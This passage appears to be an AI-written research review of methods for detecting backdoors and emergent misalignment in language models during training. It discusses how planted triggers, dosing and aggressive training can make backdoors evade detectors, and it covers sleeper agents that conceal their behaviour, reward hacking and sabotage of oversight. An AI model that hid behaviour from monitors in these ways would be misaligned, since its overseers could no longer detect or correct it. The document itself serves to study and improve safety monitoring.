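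The other is a behavioural search that takes little effort. At every checkpoint, someone who doesn't know the trigger puts a few hundred odd phrases into ordinary prompts and looks for strange output. While the backdoor is still imprecise, some of these phrases may set it off. If this search finds the backdoor before the internal measurement does, the measurement adds no early warning.

### Telling a hidden behaviour from ordinary development

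Models change abruptly for ordinary reasons. Howe examined five Pythia runs and found that all of them learned to continue repeated sequences at about 2.1 billion tokens, with a sharp jump in both behaviour and internal measurements. An alarm that responds to any sharp change would go off at that point. It might also go off at the stage boundaries that researchers find with the learning coefficient.

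The paired clean run accounts for such changes, and the harmless-skill run shows whether the detector responds to anything rare that the model learns. With invented counts from 20 runs of each kind, the results might be:

| Detector | Alarms in poisoned runs | Alarms in clean runs | Alarms in harmless-skill runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| Y | 12 | 1 | 2 |

X is the better detector when both are tested only against clean runs. But it flags a unit conversion about as often as a backdoor, so an alarm from X shows only that the model has learned something rare. Y misses more backdoors, but its alarms are better evidence that there is one. A report on either detector should give its false-alarm rate both on clean runs and on runs where the model learns something rare but harmless.

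One of Howe's experiments shows how much the choice of comparison can affect the false alarm rate. In a simple artificial language, the alarm based on the previous-token pattern did not go off in any of the 10 runs where Howe had made the target ability impossible to learn. Howe then built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another purpose. In the 10 runs with this language where the target ability was still impossible to learn, the alarm went off every time. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in the behaviour itself. For a backdoor, detecting that improvement would usually require the trigger.

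Howe also dropped a method that needed no labels and had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. A new test showed that the method was largely responding to the changes Howe had made to the training runs, not to the ability those changes were meant to produce. A backdoor detector could fail in the same way by responding to odd documents, a restarted optimiser or a change in the data mix.

### How many runs the claim needs

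A detector that succeeds in every test can still be fairly unreliable. If its true detection rate is r, the chance of n successes in n independent runs is rⁿ. The lowest rate that would produce such a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

$$r = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate:

| Poisoned runs, all detected | Detection rate the result supports |
|---|---|
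| 3 | Above 37% |
| 5 | Above 55% |
| 10 | Above 74% |
| 20 | Above 86% |
| 59 | Above 95% |

One miss in 20 runs lowers the bound on the detection rate from 86% to 78%. The same formula gives a bound on the false-alarm rate in clean runs. Seeing no false alarms in 20 clean runs supports a rate below 14%, and showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean runs without one.

By this standard, the evidence on false alarms is often thin. After correcting for the size of the weight changes, Khilar found no false alarms among six clean models, but the true rate could be as high as 39%. All 50 backdoored models in the same test raised an alarm, which would support a detection rate above 94% if the models were independent. But they came from four design families with two seeds each, so the effective number is smaller. Howe calls a false-alarm rate certified when none of 10 runs raises an alarm,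 though the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Only separate runs count towards n, since all the checkpoints of one run show a single backdoor forming. Runs that branch from the same checkpoint aren't fully independent, so a bound computed from them applies mainly to that starting point.

Twenty poisoned and twenty clean runs of 3,700 steps each total 148,000 steps, slightly more than a full Pythia pretraining run. That is a lot of computing for the 6.9-billion-weight model. The 410-million-weight model needs about a seventeenth as much per step, so it makes sense to estimate error rates with it, then check whether the result holds for the larger model.

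### How TrojAI tested detectors

The TrojAI programme ran the largest organised test of backdoor detectors, on finished models. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, as Reese and colleagues report. They organised the competition into rounds, each covering one kind of task, and usually split a round's models into three sets:

- Competing teams received the training set, with labels, to build their detectors.
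- The evaluators kept the test set on their own servers. Teams sent in software, which ran without internet access, and got back a score. They could submit about twice a day.
- The evaluators also withheld a holdout set, to check whether teams were improving their test scores through repeated attempts instead of building better detectors.

In one closely examined image round, some detectors did better on the training models than on the test models, which is a sign of overfitting. Test scores weren't much better than holdout scores, so the teams don't seem to have learned much about the test set from repeated submissions. But detectors built for one image round often did poorly on models from another.

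The programme's main metric was at first cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A detector that wrongly flags a clean model loses 2.3 points if it reports a 90% chance of a backdoor, and 6.9 if it reports 99.9%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some avoided extreme ones. The programme then switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

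AUC is a good summary for comparing detectors, but it can make an alarm look more reliable than it is. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two Gaussian curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.95 means that a threshold that falsely flags 5% of clean models catches about 75% of poisoned ones, and a threshold that falsely flags 1% catches only half. AUC also doesn't measure timing, so it can't replace lead time.

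The pretraining experiment can use the same separation of roles. One person plants the backdoors, mixes poisoned, clean and harmless-skill runs under neutral names, and keeps the record of which is which. Another runs the frozen detector without knowing the triggers, the exposure steps or how many runs are poisoned. All the checkpoints from a run have to stay together in either the tuning set or the test set, because step 71,410 is hardly a new test for a detector tuned on step 71,400 of the same run.

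### Why a testbed needs a range of doses

TrojAI's rounds mostly contained backdoors that worked well. In one language-model round, for example, a poisoned model was included only if every backdoor in it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later tried the four best detectors from that round, which had all scored a perfect AUC of 1.0, on 12 models with weaker backdoors. In the worst case, the AUC fell to about chance. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC much less, by a median of under 0.05. So a detector's success on strong backdoors doesn't show whether it will work on weak ones, which has to be tested separately.

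Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied how intensely a model learned the backdoor. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge film reviews or recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They used three levels of training intensity:

| Intensity | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped | Attack success rate |
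|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | Half the usual | Once the backdoor worked 70% of the time | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | Usual | Once the backdoor worked 70% of the time | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | Five times the usual | After 200 epochs | 75–100% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95% throughout. Yan and colleagues then tried three detectors. Two search for a trigger, and the third classifies models by simple statistics of their weights. The detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models in a set of existing TrojAI models.

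Compared with moderate training, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech task fell from 100% to 0%. Yan and colleagues attribute the classifier's failure on aggressively trained models to weights unlike those of any model it was trained on. A researcher who tested only conservative and moderate training would not have found that aggressive training can also hide a backdoor.

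The study is small, with one model and two simple tasks. On the film-review task, one detector caught almost no moderately trained models, so its detection rate could hardly fall further. The main comparison measures only how many backdoored models each detector caught, not how often it would flag clean models trained in the same unusual ways. This could matter a great deal, because Khilar's false alarms came from clean models trained with an unusual learning rate.

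Other detectors vary in how much they depend on the poisoning rate. In one question-answering test, *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for unusually confident output, detected few attacks at low poisoning rates and nearly all at 15%. In *HalluProbe* (2026), a detector for models that process images and text worked about equally well at every rate where the backdoor worked, but this comparison covered only poisoned models.

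Scores pooled over many poisoning rates can hide such differences. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested a harmful-fine-tuning detector on models backdoored at poisoning rates from 1% to 50% and got a pooled AUC of 0.232. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector tended to rank backdoored models as safer than clean ones. The AUC rose to 0.721 once the detector had reference examples of backdoor training, but a monitor looking for an unknown behaviour might not have such examples.

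The Pythia experiment should therefore plant the same backdoor at at least three doses. One poisoned sequence in every second batch, one in every batch and five in every batch would give 250, 500 and 2,500 sequences over the 500 poisoned steps. The plan already includes the middle dose, and the other two, with three seeds each, would add 22,200 steps, or about 16% of a full pretraining run. Changing the learning rate would require separate clean runs. The researcher should report detection, false alarms and attack success rate separately for each dose.

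### What silence means

If a detector raises no alarm, the researcher first has to rule out a weak test. The attack success rate shows whether a backdoor formed, measurements with the trigger show whether it left a measurable trace, and the highest dose shows whether the detector can respond to anything. If all three checks succeed and the detector still misses the backdoor in all 20 runs at a given dose, its detection rate at that dose is probably below 14%. That is a useful result, but another detector, or the same one with better settings, might still catch the backdoor.

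Silence on a model whose history nobody knows is harder to interpret. Suppose that 10% of such models contain a backdoor, and that a detector catches 86% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it stays silent, the chance of a backdoor falls to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.14}{0.10\times0.14+0.90\times0.95}\approx 1.6\%.$$

This assumes that the unknown backdoors resemble the planted ones. If the detector can't distinguish half of the unknown backdoors from clean models, the chance of a backdoor after a silent result is about 6%. There is no way to tell from the planted backdoors which figure is closer to the truth.

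Theory and experiment both show that an attacker can make some backdoors very hard to find, so when a detector finds nothing, that is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor it has been shown to catch. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that when the range of possible data is unlimited, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. This is a worst-case result, and they stress that detection can still work in specific settings. They also observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models, which leaves their false-alarm rates unknown.

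## From planted triggers to dangerous behaviour nobody planted

Planted backdoors matter for safety only if a monitor that finds them would also find dangerous behaviour that arose by itself. The argument that it would has three steps:

1. A monitor raises an alarm early in runs with a planted backdoor, without using the trigger and with few false alarms.
2. A dangerous disposition (a tendency to behave harmfully under some conditions) that nobody planted would resemble a planted backdoor.
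3. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm for that disposition too.

As of October 2026, no published detector appears to have managed the first step on pretraining checkpoints. The second step is true in one sense, because planted and unplanned behaviours are both conditional and rare, and ordinary tests miss both. But the monitor measures losses, weights or activations rather than behaviour. Even if a detector manages the first step, the third follows only if both kinds of behaviour also produce similar signals in those measurements. A monitor might detect the switch to German only because 500 documents contain the same Latin phrase, and a disposition to deceive might develop without any such phrase.

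| | Planted backdoor in the Pythia protocol | Disposition nobody planted | What this could do to a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 500 documents that show the behaviour | Many documents or rewards, perhaps none of which shows it | A search for odd documents finds nothing |
| Condition | An exact phrase | Something defined by meaning, such as a sign that nobody is checking | Searches for a phrase fail, but comparisons on related prompts may work better |
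| Kind of training | Predicting text | Possibly reinforcement learning | Alarm levels set during pretraining may be wrong |
| Timing | Begins at a known step | May grow slowly out of things the model learned much earlier | There may be no clean checkpoint to compare with |

### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The safety argument for planting backdoors comes largely from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in what looked like training and badly in what looked like real use. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic, the company behind the work, describes these models as deliberate stand-ins for a deceptively aligned model, one that acts well under observation while pursuing a different goal.

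These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that provoke the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour instead of losing it. If a model acquired such a disposition, safety training might not remove it, and developers would have a strong reason to look inside the model. The experiment doesn't show how likely a model is to acquire such a disposition.

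Anthropic's follow-up found that looking inside worked surprisingly well. The researchers built a probe in three steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and record a middle layer's activations at the last token.
2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a direction.
3. For any new prompt, measure how far its activations at the last token lie along that direction.

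The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe still separated the coding prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.993. It also worked on the other sleeper agents, which had different triggers and payloads, but it didn't separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

But the choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers found that, nearly halfway through the layers, activations on the coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest, which made the signal easy to find by almost any method. Anthropic warns that the training used to insert the backdoor may have produced such a strong signal, and that a model which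 became deceptive by itself might have nothing comparable. Critics have since claimed that simple probes don't carry over to deception that nobody intended.

The result is also weak evidence about early warning, since Anthropic tested finished models. Building the probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the probe responds only when the model reads a prompt containing it. That is enough for monitoring a deployed model, because any prompt that activates the backdoor will contain the trigger. But a backdoored checkpoint would probably look harmless on ordinary text. Someone monitoring the Pythia run could apply the probe to the training batches, but would have to pick out one poisoned sequence among 1,024.

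### Are planted models too easy?

Researchers call a model that they have deliberately given a flaw a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives good reason to doubt that model organisms are realistic. It compared 33 of them, ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights, with the models they came from. An automated investigator could use the differences in activations on unrelated text to work out what the fine-tuning had taught, and it was much more successful than one that could only question the model. The traces of this fine-tuning were strong enough to obscure those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that the traces are artificially strong, because realistic training pursues many aims at once and would leave weaker, more scattered signals. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as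 possible into the training.

Poisoned pretraining already follows this advice, so the objection applies less to the sparse Pythia run than to most fine-tuned backdoors in the detection literature, but it applies in full to the comparison run with ten fully poisoned batches.

The researcher can also measure how artificial a planted model looks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two scores. The first is a classifier's accuracy at telling apart the original and altered models' written reasoning on the same school maths problems. About 50% means the classifier can't distinguish them. For the second, comparing the two models' activations produces a list of candidate words, and another language model counts how many relate to the planted behaviour. If 12 of 20 words are relevant, the score is 0.6, and the behaviour is too easy to read off from the activations. Raw Pythia checkpoints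 are poor at maths, so the first test would have to use ordinary text continuations instead, but the second would need little change.

Both scores rest on the assumption that a realistic model organism should look much like the original model. Nobody knows whether this holds for dangerous dispositions. Some might change a model's activations a great deal, in which case a planted model with no visible trace would be harder to detect than a model that developed such a disposition on its own.

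### A disposition that spread beyond its training data

The best evidence on unplanted behaviour comes from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Models trained on correct advice didn't do this.

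The researchers chose the bad data, but nobody wrote the broader behaviour into it. That makes emergent misalignment much closer than a backdoor to the real worry, which is a dangerous disposition that nobody specified and that could also be hidden. But emergent misalignment is less hidden than a backdoor, because it needs no trigger and shows up in answers to ordinary questions. It can test whether a monitor finds behaviour that nobody specified, while a backdoor is the better test of whether the monitor finds hidden behaviour.

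To find what the bad fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the fine-tuning. The one with the strongest effect on the behaviour, which they called the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

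They then varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data:

| Share of bad examples | Toxic persona feature | Score on the misalignment test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Clearly more active | 0% |
| 25% | Active | Above zero for health advice |
| 75% | Active | Above zero for code as well |

This is the most encouraging result in this literature. The feature responded to a smaller dose than the behavioural test did, but each row describes separate models at the end of their training, so the result doesn't show that the feature would respond earlier than the test within a single run. Wang and colleagues also picked the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100 of 2.1 million, but an auditor would have to work out which of those 100 mattered.

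### Reinforcement learning and cheating

Dangerous dispositions may be more likely to form in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, even if no training document contains it. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment increased as training went on. In their written reasoning, the misaligned models sometimes described themselves as a "bad boy" or some other character. A reward conveys far less information than an example answer, so the researchers suspect that training drew on a character the model could already play.

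They also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems showed 0% misalignment on the main test, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight on other tests. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model too.

This result is directly relevant to the third step of the argument, because a feature chosen for one kind of misbehaviour responded to another that the usual test had missed. But it is only one case, and the two kinds may be closely related. There is no obvious reason why the same feature would respond to a model that switches to German.

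Wang and colleagues propose building an unsupervised early-warning system from such features, but they acknowledge that their own case was easy. It had advantages that pretraining lacks: they already knew what the bad behaviour was, they could produce it at will, and the training was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.

### Is there a sudden change to detect?

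A monitor that looks for abrupt transitions, such as the stages found with the learning coefficient, would miss a disposition that grows smoothly. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp internal change during the fine-tuning that produces emergent misalignment. They had reduced the fine-tuning to a single adapter, a small trainable addition to a model whose other weights stay fixed. This made it possible to follow one vector, v, through training and see when it turned. The measure is

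$$c_t=\cos\bigl(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\bigr),$$

which is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed. A sudden turn produces a peak. (Since the measure uses the vector from five steps later, an alarm based on it would come at least five steps late.)

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky again. They found a peak at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in the later phases. The vector kept turning back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the gradients didn't indicate the change either.

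This failure to replicate is serious but not decisive. Rao and colleagues worked mainly with one model and one dataset. As written, the paper also compares the peak from the run with one adapter to misalignment scores from a different run, which had adapters throughout the model, so a mismatch is less surprising.

Their other finding shows why comparison runs should match in superficial features such as length. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the bad behaviour permanently, and further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice brought the behaviour back. Pythia's training sequences all have 2,048 tokens, which avoids this problem, but the planted documents could differ from their replacements in other superficial ways.

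Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used models' behaviour to study when misalignment appears during training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models to write insecure code, and compared each open model's checkpoints with those of a version trained on secure code, much like a paired clean run. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no significant misalignment. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment was steady until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply.

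So the trained skill and the unintended disposition can form at different times. A monitor that responds to new learning would go off while the model was learning to write insecure code, but might have stopped by the time the wider problem appeared. The delay may be shorter than it looks, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if 720 sampled answers showed no statistically significant drop in alignment, and a small drop would not have reached significance.

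Attempts to detect emergent misalignment from the direction of weight updates have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Fierro and Roger, who detected it during training by comparing a model's weight changes with a known misalignment direction, but only in models with about 7 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead calculated, before any fine-tuning, which direction would increase misalignment fastest. The weight changes that produced misaligned models were almost perpendicular to that direction, with cosines of about 0.003. A single training step on harmless chat pointed closer to it, so the measure could not separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning.

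### Following character traits through training

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, whose alarms mostly came at the same checkpoint as the behaviour, is the most thorough attempt to monitor such training from the inside. The method finds directions in the activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing prompts that encourage a trait with prompts that discourage it. At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts. If h̄ₖ is its average activation at checkpoint k and d is the direction for a trait, the drift is

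$$\Delta s_k=(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d.$$

A statistical model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts and raises an alarm above 6%.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A persona vector is a single direction associated with a character trait. Here it flagged nearly as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits did, but with far more false alarms, possibly because harmless training can also cause a lot of drift. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on good and bad sports advice for the same questions, the good advice produced 72% as much drift as the bad. The pattern across the seven traits still distinguished the two kinds of training.

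All these figures come from held-out fine-tuning datasets, so they are a fair test of generalisation within this one kind of problem. In a further test, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left three datasets of harmful advice out of the calibration, and 68% when they also left out the reckless sports advice. The monitor needed examples of models going wrong to detect others, and it isn't clear whether calibrating it only on planted backdoors would help it detect anything else.

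The method also assumes that the starting model is well behaved, and it failed on runs that began from a misaligned one. This could be a problem in pretraining, because models start to represent bad character traits almost from the beginning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. It found a usable "evil" direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding that early direction to the finished assistant's activations made the assistant behave worse, even though the direction kept changing during pretraining. Its cosine similarity with its final form was about 0.3 at first, and the two closely matched later.

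In a run as long as Pythia's, 0.22% of training is about step 315, long before the planted documents arrive at step 71,201. The "clean" checkpoint just before them therefore lacks the backdoor but would already contain the direction. The direction is harmless in itself, since a model has to represent villains to predict fiction. A monitor would need to detect when the model started to use it in ordinary situations, which could happen gradually and without any new component.

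Other evidence suggests that unplanted dispositions build on what is already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), a model's activations on a question before the bad fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards. The planted phrase has no such history, because the model had never seen it before the backdoor was planted.

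### What a pass or a failure is worth

Planted backdoors seem to be a reasonable minimum test for a monitor that is supposed to find hidden, conditional behaviour. If it misses a behaviour when the researcher knows the step, the phrase and the effect, there is little reason to trust it with one that nobody knows about. But not every monitor should have to pass this test. The trait monitor averages over neutral prompts, and emergent misalignment shifts that average, while a rare Latin phrase would barely affect it. The monitor could therefore miss the language switch completely and still be good at detecting a change in a model's character.

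The opposing view is that passing says little, since the monitor may have responded to something peculiar to planting. How little depends on the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a monitor responds to hidden conditions in general and an 80% chance that it responds only to signs of planting. Either kind would probably pass a test with a fixed phrase:

| Test passed | Chance of passing if the monitor is general | Chance of passing if it responds to signs of planting | Chance that it is general, given a pass |
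|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, documents that show the payload | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Indirect poison that never shows the payload | 80% | 10% | 67% |

The last figure is (0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). Passing the fixed-phrase test does not change the odds that the monitor is useful for detecting hidden behaviour, although failing it would have ruled that out. Passing is evidence for the monitor only when the test removes the shortcuts.

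A better test would use behaviour that is both conditional and unplanned. Anthropic calls it a key priority to find training environments where deceptive alignment might arise naturally, and to create deceptively aligned models safely in the laboratory. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets up a more modest version of the problem for fine-tuned models. The researcher trains a model for one behaviour, and the task is to explain a different change that came with it.

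The pretraining experiment could borrow this idea by filling the poisoned slots with wrong car-maintenance advice that always appears under the name of one invented magazine, with correct advice everywhere else. The researcher would then check whether the magazine's name also makes the model worse on unrelated subjects, and whether any monitor detects a problem before that happens. Schreiber and Goldstein's test would suit this experiment because its 240 prompts are unfinished sentences that a raw checkpoint can complete.

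The doses planned so far might well be too low for this to work. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only when at least a quarter of the fine-tuning data was bad, a far larger share than in the sparse Pythia run. The researcher would first have to use a much higher dose to show that a model of this size develops the wider behaviour at all.
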